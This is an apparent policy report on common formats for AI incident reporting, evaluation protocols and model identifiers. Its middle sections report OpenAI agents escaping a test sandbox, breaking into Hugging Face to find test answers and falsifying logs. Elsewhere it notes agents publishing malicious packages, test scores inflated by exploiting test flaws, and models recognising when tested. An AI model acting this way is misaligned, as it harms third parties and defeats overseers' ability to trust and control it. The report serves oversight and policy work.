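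The country where an accident happens must notify the other countries involved, including those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. It then investigates, and those countries may send representatives. Under the annex, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents. Police and courts can still investigate who was at fault, but they must do so separately, and the annex limits their use of evidence such as cockpit recordings. This gives pilots and mechanics less reason to withhold information.

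Investigators also code the facts using a shared taxonomy called ADREP, which covers details such as the type of occurrence and the phase of flight. If investigators in Peru and Norway each code a bird strike during take-off, an analyst can count the two events together without reading either report.

Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a country that cannot fully follow an international aviation standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference, and the organization then tells the other members. This rule lets states adopt a common text without first making their laws identical. An AI agreement could include the same rule. For example, a state whose law allows 15 days for a report could accept a five-day standard and declare the difference.

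The nuclear industry's event scale is simpler, with seven levels that run from an anomaly to a major accident. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Early ratings are provisional. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. Officials consider both the harm to people and the environment and how many layers of protection failed, so a reactor can receive a rating when its backup systems fail and nobody is hurt.

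A government's duty to warn its neighbours comes from a separate convention, not from the scale. States adopted the convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and the scale followed in 1990.

Both industries have an advantage over AI because a crashed airliner or a radioactive cloud is hard to hide. When an AI model misbehaves inside a laboratory, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence.

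### The Hugging Face breach in the OECD's format

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria in eight groups, most of them optional. The OECD defines an AI incident as one that has led to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Its news monitor also has a third category, complementary information. OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) places an article about planned talks in this category because the article described no harm or immediate danger.

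A case from the summer of 2026 shows how the format works. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents built on those models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and apparently nobody had told them to do this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

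Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own.

Under the framework's eight headings, a report might read as follows:

| Group of fields | Possible entry |
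|---|---|
| Incident details | OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, June to July 2026 |
| Harm | Unauthorised access to a company's systems; no known injuries |
| People and planet | Hugging Face; possibly its customers and partners |
| Economic context | AI development; internal testing, not a commercial service |
| Data and input | A set of cybersecurity tasks |
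| AI model | GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model |
| Task and output | Autonomous hacking; about 700 agents took part in the attack |
| Other information | Statements by both companies; a report by outside investigators |

An incident can be hard to date, so a useful format would have separate fields for when it began, when the developer detected it and when the public learned of it. The outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

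Accounts of the breach refer to the main unreleased model as "an even more capable pre-release model", "IM1" and the "Highly Persistent Internal Model". A researcher searching a database by name could easily count one model as three, which a shared model identifier would prevent.

The table also leaves out much of what a safety researcher would want to know. Arnold and Llerena list questions that remained open in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards this behaviour, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A format for frontier AI would need fields for these facts as well as the general fields that also suit a report on a biased hiring program.

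### The same breach under different laws

The European Union, California and New York all require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents, but under different conditions. In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duty, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet it.

| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
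| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model | Same definition as California |
| Deadline | Act: without undue delay. Code: from 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
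| Recipient | European AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office |

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as the other two states. If a developer learned on 1 July of a cybersecurity breach that met every definition, its report would be due in New York on 4 July, in Europe on 6 July and in California on 16 July. A common format would let the developer write one report for all three.

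A common format would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Three of the four categories in SB 53 apply only if someone has been harmed. Under the law, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

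The fourth category does not require an injury. It covers a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. On the first condition, Arnold and Llerena noted that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood reported that some agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The third condition is still difficult to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited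 financial damage.

A developer may not be able to tell whether an event shows an increased risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law therefore requires developers to reach a conclusion before they file the report that would help them reach it. Even when an incident is reportable, the report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description.

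In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the act's wording may not have required it to. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the harms the definition lists, only harm to property was relevant, and that seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice do cover serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had signed the code, but neither document binds a court.

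It is also uncertain how far the act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way, which made it easier to apply the act. The act might not have covered an incident involving only the unreleased model.

OpenAI's notification is therefore weak evidence of how well the European duty works in general. LawAI points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some malicious. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

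### Attempts to close the gaps

In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, made seven recommendations based on these cases. A technical specification could help with two of them, which are to trace agents more reliably to whoever runs them and to specify what data developers must preserve. The other five depend on new duties or legal protections:

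- Developers would have to report near misses.
- They would also have to report incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases.
- Governments would try out "safe harbour" rules, which protect those who report early and candidly.
- Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and governments would check that they did and share the lessons with the industry.

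The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why Kara wants investigations to be independent. METR and Redwood had access for 18 days, and only because OpenAI allowed it. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. An aviation investigator would normally examine these points.

California's attorney general is investigating the breach. As a first step towards a wider reporting duty, the state's executive order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. LawAI has proposed a list of events that would be reportable even if they harmed nobody, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. These are easier to recognise than an increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI would also let the Office of Emergency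 Services add categories by regulation, much as the postal union's council amends detailed rules between congresses.

OpenAI asked California in August to widen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The fairly narrow trigger it suggested covered conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Writing on the company's behalf, Lehane (2026) added in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to give affected organisations prompt written notice of such breaches.

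Lehane also promised a framework for reporting serious cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intentions or established limits. LawAI later noted that OpenAI had published a framework for sharing information voluntarily. Other developers may be less willing to do the same, and OpenAI could change its mind under competitive pressure.

All these measures depend on a developer being able to see what its models are doing. With open models, which anyone can download and run, it often can't. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers. They showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. Frontier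 developers would not necessarily have known about a real attack of this kind.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. They would choose which systems to cover based on the systems' autonomy, tools and setting, rather than the computing power used to train them. Such a scheme needs a common format more than the current laws do, because officials can discuss incidents by telephone with a handful of developers but not with thousands of hospitals and banks.

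The memo also warns that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. The OECD's framework is a start, but governments need not adopt it, and the three American laws do not require its fields.

### Washington and Beijing agree on a channel

The United States and China have taken the opposite approach, agreeing to notify each other before agreeing on what to report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that it was for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, one of the main disputes between the two countries.

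Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what either side would disclose.

The two governments described the channel in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which refers to "SI incidents" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese text, which refers to "AI incidents". The difference is harmless in a press release, but it would matter more in an alert if one side used its term only for the most advanced models and the other used its term for any AI system.

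Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent said that the next talks would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced an agreement on a different subject, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

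*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had recommended a fuller arrangement with four tasks. The first was to develop shared definitions and categories of incidents. The others were routine information exchange, notification procedures, and joint review after an incident.

Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company the way they broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might think the intrusion was a deliberate attack by the United States. The US government would want to explain quickly which systems were involved, when the intrusion began, whether it had stopped and whether anyone had ordered it. Both governments would want that message to be clear, and these four fields would be a reasonable start for a common format.

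That incentive disappears if the failure stays inside a laboratory, because the developer's government then loses nothing by staying silent. Neither a telephone line nor a form solves this collaboration problem. Governments are therefore more likely to use the channel to report accidents that the other side has already noticed or soon will.

### What a form can do without a duty to file

A sceptic could argue that even a well-designed form will produce little if nobody has to file it, and there is plenty of evidence for this from 2026. Seven months after California's law took effect, the chair of a state legislative committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The public learned about several breaches only because a victim, a journalist or the developer chose to disclose them.

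Voluntary records can also mislead. Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents in a year, and one files 40 reports while the other files five. Even if both fill in the same fields consistently, the less candid company looks eight times as safe. Using the database to rank companies would therefore reward them for reporting fewer of their incidents.

It makes sense to start with the format because developers already disclose some incidents without being required to. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents of their own within days. If their reports had used common fields, researchers could have compared how long each company took to notice the problem and which safeguards had failed. Those comparisons are useful even if some incidents go unreported, since a single well-described failure can show other developers what to check.

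The format would also add fairly little work for developers that already investigate their incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal response plan that uses broader definitions than the law does. Staff establish an incident's cause, scope and impact, and the company then checks whether any law requires a report. So most of the information exists before anyone fills in an official form.

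History doesn't show that a common format has to come before a duty to report. After Chernobyl, states accepted a duty to notify one another of accidents before they had a severity scale, although the treaty listed the basic facts a notice must contain. On ship radio, common signals came before the duty to keep watch. Agreeing on an AI format early would at least save time after a disaster, when governments may be ready to require reports but have little patience for arguing over which fields to include.

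A middle course is to reward filing. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential safety reports to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. In Europe, an AI developer that follows the code does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report, but it gets no comparable protection from penalties. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus its enforcement on monitoring them instead of sanctioning them.

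## Common protocols for testing AI models

The Hugging Face breach began with a hacking test. Developers and governments run such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it or rely on it, and they often need to compare scores from different laboratories. These comparisons mean little unless the laboratories followed the same protocol, or at least know where their protocols differed.

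### What a protocol has to fix

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice on how to design a protocol. NAAIMES stands for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), through which nine countries and the European Union work on testing methods. Two testers who want comparable results have to settle at least eight things:

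| Part of the protocol | What the testers must agree on | How a difference can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which company runs it | Some providers compress a model to save money, which can weaken it |
| Task set | Which tasks, in which edition | A revised set may be easier |
| Tools and surrounding software | Internet access, programs the model may use, the software that runs it step by step | A model may finish a long task only if the software retries failed actions |
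| Prompts | The wording and layout of instructions | A model may misread a layout that suits its rival |
| Effort to draw out ability | Time spent improving prompts, computing budget, whether safeguards are on | A refusal can look like inability |
| Attempts | How many tries, and how they count | More tries usually mean more successes |
| Scoring | An answer key, or a grader with written criteria | A lenient grader raises every score |
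| Uncertainty | How many repeat runs, and how to state the margin of error | Readers may mistake luck for ability |

Some of these settings affect results more than an outsider might expect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any succeeds, the model's chance rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

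The computing budget can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so the test had not reached the limit of the model's ability.

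A common protocol need not give every model identical prompts. NAAIMES recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders, but not always the same prompts and settings. If testers want to measure each model's best performance, a prompt that suits only one model gives misleading results for the others. They could instead standardise the effort, for example by allowing 20 hours to improve the prompts for each model.

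### Two institutes and one model

Suppose institutes A and B each test the same model on 200 hacking tasks. A reports that the model solved 124 tasks (62%), and B reports that it solved 142 (71%).

If each institute drew its own tasks at random from a large pool, the two results are independent samples. The standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.4 percentage points for A and 3.2 for B. The standard error of the gap is √(3.4² + 3.2²), or about 4.7 points. Chance could explain the gap, because even if the model were equally good at both institutes, a gap of 9 points or more would occur about one time in 18. The normalised error, the measure that physical laboratories use, is 0.98, just inside their limit of 1.

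If both institutes used the same 200 tasks, this calculation throws away information. Some tasks are easy for the model wherever it takes the test and others are too hard, and neither kind helps to explain the gap. A paired analysis looks at the tasks on which the two institutes got different results. If *b* is the number solved only at B and *c* the number solved only at A, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The same two scores can lead to different conclusions:

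| Number of tasks | Results mostly match | Results unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at both institutes | 116 | 88 |
| Solved only at B | 26 | 54 |
| Solved only at A | 8 | 36 |
| Solved at neither | 50 | 22 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |

In the first case, the gap is more than three standard errors, and chance would produce a split this lopsided only about three times in 1,000. In the second case, the paired analysis gives the same answer as the simple one. The institutes can't tell which case applies unless they share their results for each task, so a protocol should require them to record those results.

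If chance can't explain a gap between two scores, the institutes still have to find its cause. Suppose B gave the model a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code, and A did not. Of the 200 tasks, 40 involve a program that is hard to understand without one. The model solves 24 of these at B and 6 at A, and it solves 118 of the other 160 at each institute. The decompiler then accounts for the whole difference of 18 tasks, and A can confirm this by repeating the test with the tool. Both scores are correct for the conditions tested, but anyone worried about real attackers should probably prefer B's, since attackers can get decompilers too.

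If testers adjust a prompt until it does well on certain tasks, the final score on those tasks will be too high. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and keeping 20 to 30% untouched for the final score. With 200 tasks, that might leave 50 for the final score. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores would then double to 9.4 points, and a gap of 9 points could easily be due to chance. Institutes that want both well-tuned prompts and precise scores need many more tasks.

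### The Network's joint tests and guidance

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise that month, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The tests covered academic knowledge, multilingual ability and whether the model invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Small differences in method affected the results for the same model.

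Singapore led a second exercise in February 2025 on whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automatic graders did not always agree with human ones. A country that relied on English test results could therefore misjudge how well a model's safeguards would work in its own languages.

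The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The participants were mainly looking for problems with the testing methods, so the exercise provides little evidence about which agents are dangerous.

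In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. A narrower technical purpose may also be easier to defend in countries where "AI safety" has become a partisan phrase.

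The Network completed its first guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for outside testers who use existing tests and grade the answers automatically, often with another AI model. Besides the advice on prompts and spare tasks, it recommends that they:

- check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement;
- keep complete logs, together with the model version, the provider and every setting;
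- read transcripts of failed or odd runs, because a model may have misunderstood the instructions or found a way to cheat;
- report a margin of error with every score.

The guidance leaves out much of what matters most for frontier AI. It does not cover how to design a new test or interpret a result, and it excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not specify which steps a laboratory with little money may skip, which matters if poorer countries are to take part. Many of its practices apply to agents, but it refers testers elsewhere for the difficulties specific to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

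Members also haven't settled how to test a complete product, such as a hospital chatbot that combines a model with filters, patient records and instructions from the hospital. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that most research has tested models alone, although people use complete products.

### Texts from NIST, the ITU and OpenAI

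The Network's guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST opened the draft for comment from January to March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). It came from CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models for the US government, which was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

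The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the result. For example, testers should decide what they want to measure before they pick a test, and should consider carefully whether to allow internet access, because a model may look up the answers. They should also avoid claims that go beyond the test (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The draft does not prescribe one set of tasks, tools or budgets, so two laboratories could both follow it and still get scores that nobody should compare, although a reader would have a better chance of finding out why.

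In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrated on average success. They asked for repeated runs as a basic requirement, and they use five per task in their own research. A single run could give the same 70% score to an agent that always fails on the same tasks and to one that fails on different tasks each time. Only the first agent's owner can prevent failures by keeping it away from certain tasks. In their tests of 14 models, reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily.

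The United States clearly influenced the Network's text. NIST (2026) wrote that the "preliminary consensus" at the San Diego meeting reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests. This is a mild case of the pattern Krasner found in telecommunications, because the guidance also uses British advice on drawing out a model's abilities and recommends British and Singaporean testing software, and a country that adopts it gives up very little.

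The ITU already has a formal standard on the subject. Recommendation F.748.44 concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The record in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) shows that it went through the union's fast procedure in 51 days, from consent on 24 January to approval on 16 March 2025. It sets out a common structure for a benchmark, meaning a standardised test:

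- the abilities to test, which are understanding, generation, reasoning and knowledge, along with reliability and robustness;
- the datasets, methods and tools for testing them;
- automatic and manual ways of evaluating the answers.

None of the standard's main headings concerns misuse or dangerous capabilities, and one of its stated purposes is to help users choose products. It would be more useful to a company comparing customer-service models than to an official worried about biological weapons. This focus may also help explain why the standard passed so quickly, since states have little to disagree about in a text on product quality. A broader ITU framework, F.748.77, followed in March 2026 and adds security to the general criteria, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*. China belongs to the ITU but not to the Network, so ITU texts are among the few on AI testing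 that both Chinese and American officials can help write.

OpenAI's playbook deals more directly with frontier AI and distinguishes three claims that a test might support, each needing a different set-up. To show that one model beats another, testers should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To estimate the most a model can do, they should give it the best tools and software that a capable user would have. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount. Reports would state which claim the test supports, exactly what was tested, what budget the testers allowed and how they looked for misleading results.

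One of the playbook's examples shows how much those checks can change a result. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

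The playbook does not cover tests of whether a model is misaligned, and OpenAI acknowledges that more work is needed on how software affects such tests. OpenAI also has an interest in the results. It asks testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its own agent software, and suggests Codex as one possible common set-up for comparing coding agents. Using Codex is reasonable for measuring what OpenAI's customers can do, but as a common set-up it might favour OpenAI's models, so a standards body would want to compare it with a rival's software first.

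### How far the comparison with physical measurement holds

Nobody has yet defined "dangerous capability" as clearly as volume is defined for laboratories that compare flasks. A test of hacking skill might involve finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it or moving unnoticed through a company's network, and a model could do well at one of these and badly at another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* sets two conditions for a valid test: the thing it is meant to measure must exist, and differences in that thing must cause the differences in scores. A general danger score might fail the first condition if "danger" is only a label for several unrelated abilities. NIST similarly doubts, in a draft on AI measurement, that any single metric could measure all of AI.

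Agreement between institutes doesn't solve this problem. As in key comparisons, a mistake that every institute makes goes unnoticed. If ten institutes use a hacking test that omits the most harmful techniques, their scores may agree closely, but all of them will understate the risk.

Models are also less stable than metal weights, because developers update them and different providers may run the same version with different settings. Laboratories can address this by comparing their results on a model whose files anyone can download and keep, as the Network did with Llama. The file then serves as the weight that travels between laboratories. If two institutes get the same score on it, they have some reason to trust each other's scores on models that only one of them can test. But downloadable models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so agreement on them may not carry over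 to those harder cases.

Publishing test questions can also make scores less reliable, because a model's score can rise if the questions end up in its training data. Weighing doesn't have this problem, since publishing the method doesn't change an object's mass. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that keeps its test data from the models' developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will start with models that interpret images as well as text.

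Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs.

The last two difficulties also affect what kind of agreement is possible. Most of a protocol is a coordination problem, since a laboratory that secretly uses different settings only makes its scores less useful. But a developer that secretly trains on the test tasks gets a better score, and an institute that wants a domestic model to look safe could secretly make little effort to draw out its abilities. A protocol can make this harder by requiring fresh tasks and full logs, or by having a second institute repeat some of the work.

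### Standardising the procedure first

These objections are serious, but they don't show that agreement must wait for a theory of dangerous capability. Engineers have long used quantities defined by a procedure. In a Rockwell hardness test, a machine presses a diamond cone or a small ball into metal with a specified force, and the depth of the dent determines the hardness number. A metal can resist scratching, bending and denting to different degrees, so it has no single "true" hardness. But a buyer and a steel mill that both follow the procedure can agree on whether a delivery meets the order's hardness requirement.

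A result such as "71% on version 2 of this hacking protocol, with these tools and this budget" has a definite meaning in the same way. Institutes could use it to track a model across versions or to check each other's work. Over time, they could also compare scores with real events and drop tests whose scores don't predict them. Physicists improved their thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, partly by noticing where the instruments gave different readings.

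This reply is weak because readers will take a score to mean more than its definite meaning. Steelmakers learned from experience which hardness numbers suit a drill bit and which suit a spring, but nobody has that experience with AI hacking scores. A minister who sees 71% may treat it as a measure of danger or, worse, treat a low score as proof of safety. Another body would have to decide what score is acceptable. Standard procedures are still worth having because institutes are already publishing scores, and without common procedures nobody can learn from differences between those scores.

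ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an American draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests to suit their own needs, instead of one test for everyone. This makes sense for a bank or hospital choosing a product. But for a few dangers that cross borders, such as help with hacking or weapons, governments need at least some tests that are the same everywhere.

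### Sharing the method and withholding the questions

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon may contain instructions for making one. Publishing the test would help people who want to make such a weapon. It would also make the test less reliable, since the questions could leak into training data. But keeping the test secret makes it hard for outsiders to check.

Canada's institute proposes "selective disclosure". In UK AISI's summary, testers would state their purpose and method clearly but withhold sensitive details, such as hazardous datasets and techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

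DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI and CAISI released in October 2026, shows that a test can give readers useful information without showing them the questions. Its 600 questions concern procedures that could serve good or bad ends. Scale published overall results for about 30 models and described the subjects, but withheld data so that models could not learn the answers. According to FedScoop, the models were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached 67%. They usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Readers have to trust Scale's experts that the answer key is right.

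That trust can fail. OpenAI's playbook treats faulty questions as a standard risk, since tests often contain wrong answers, missing files or tasks that nobody could complete. The designers of a common protocol could reduce the risk in several ways:

- They could publish a harmless set of tasks in the same format, so that anyone can check the software and the scoring.
- Institutes in different countries could review one another's hidden tasks in confidence.
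- Each institute could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its hidden task set, which would reveal any later change without revealing the tasks.

The second measure is the hardest because governments may regard their best weapons-related tests as secret. Allies could probably manage it, but the United States and China would more likely have to settle for a common method and harmless sample tasks, with each side keeping its dangerous questions secret.

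Nobody can follow a testing protocol they haven't seen. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the US government had completed its framework for testing advanced models but had not disclosed its text or metrics. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

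Later that month, however, the centre opened another draft for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI (which the White House calls "SI"). The Network's guidance had left uplift out. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, and foreign institutes can read the draft even if they never see the tests that American officials run.

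## Identifiers for AI models and agents

Testers reporting scores and officials filing incident reports have to state which model they mean, but a product name is often too vague. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 under the same name, but as of April 2024 it had not updated the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of how information attached to a model can become inaccurate.

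If names are vague, an official may mistake two versions of a model for one and apply a reassuring test result to the version that nobody tested. The official may also mistake one model for several and not notice that five incidents in different countries involved the same one.

### Four objects behind one name

People use "the model" for at least four things that need separate identifiers:

- The weights are the billions of numbers that a developer obtains by training a model.
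- A released version is what the developer offers under a particular name and date.
- A deployed system combines a version with instructions, tools, filters and data, as in a bank's customer-service assistant.
- A running agent is one copy of a deployed system at work on a task for a particular user.

A fault can enter at any of these points. A model may learn something dangerous in training, or a developer may weaken a safeguard in a new version. A bank may give its assistant access to the wrong database. An attacker may take over a single agent with instructions hidden on a web page, while thousands of agents built on the same model behave normally. Chan and colleagues compare this with aviation, where investigators need to know both the type of aircraft and the tail number of the plane that had the problem.

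### Fingerprints for weights

The most exact identifier for a model's weights is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, so nobody has to issue it, and two different files will practically never share one.

The sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a hash that begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, the hash begins ef537f25. Nothing in the two hashes shows that the sentences are almost identical.

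This makes a hash useful for detecting tampering but poor at showing which model another was derived from. The hash changes completely if someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new material), compresses it to run on cheaper computers, or saves the same numbers in another file format. Someone could evade a ban on a particular hash by altering one of the model's billions of numbers, and the model would behave the same way.

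Fine-tuning usually changes most of a model's numbers only slightly, so anyone who has the files of two models can compare them to see whether one was fine-tuned from the other. Outsiders can't do this with closed models because they don't have the files. The developer of a closed model can publish its hash, and an inspector with access can later confirm that the file matches, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet can't check this and has to trust the company.

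A useful record therefore needs a link to the model's parent as well as a hash. Suppose developers make 200 fine-tuned copies of a base model and compress each in three ways. The base model's hash matches only one of the resulting 801 files. If every record names its parent, an official can find them all. If one link in ten is missing at random, the official can trace about 180 fine-tuned copies and 486 compressed ones, but not the other 134 files.

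### From a base model to a hospital's agent

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model called Heron 2. A medical software company fine-tunes it and names the result Heron-Med. A cloud company hosts Heron-Med as a service, and a hospital connects the service to its calendar so that an agent can book appointments.

| Stage | Identifier | What it reveals | What it does not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
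| Base model | Hash of the Heron 2 weights | Exactly which file a laboratory tested | Who uses the model, or which copies derive from it |
| Fine-tuned copy | New hash, with a link to Heron 2 | Which model the software company says it started from | Whether Heron 2's safeguards survived the extra training |
| Hosted service | Service name and version, with a link to Heron-Med | Which model the cloud company says it runs | Whether it really runs that model, or what tools the hospital added |
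| Agent | A number for this agent, with links to the service and the hospital | Which agent made a booking and who answers for it | Whether the agent will behave well |

If a laboratory discovers that Heron 2 sometimes gives dangerous advice about doses, the hospital can trace its agent back to Heron 2 through the links and learn that the agent may have the same flaw. The hospital still has to test the agent, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw or made it worse. If the software company left out the link to Heron 2, the hospital won't get the warning.

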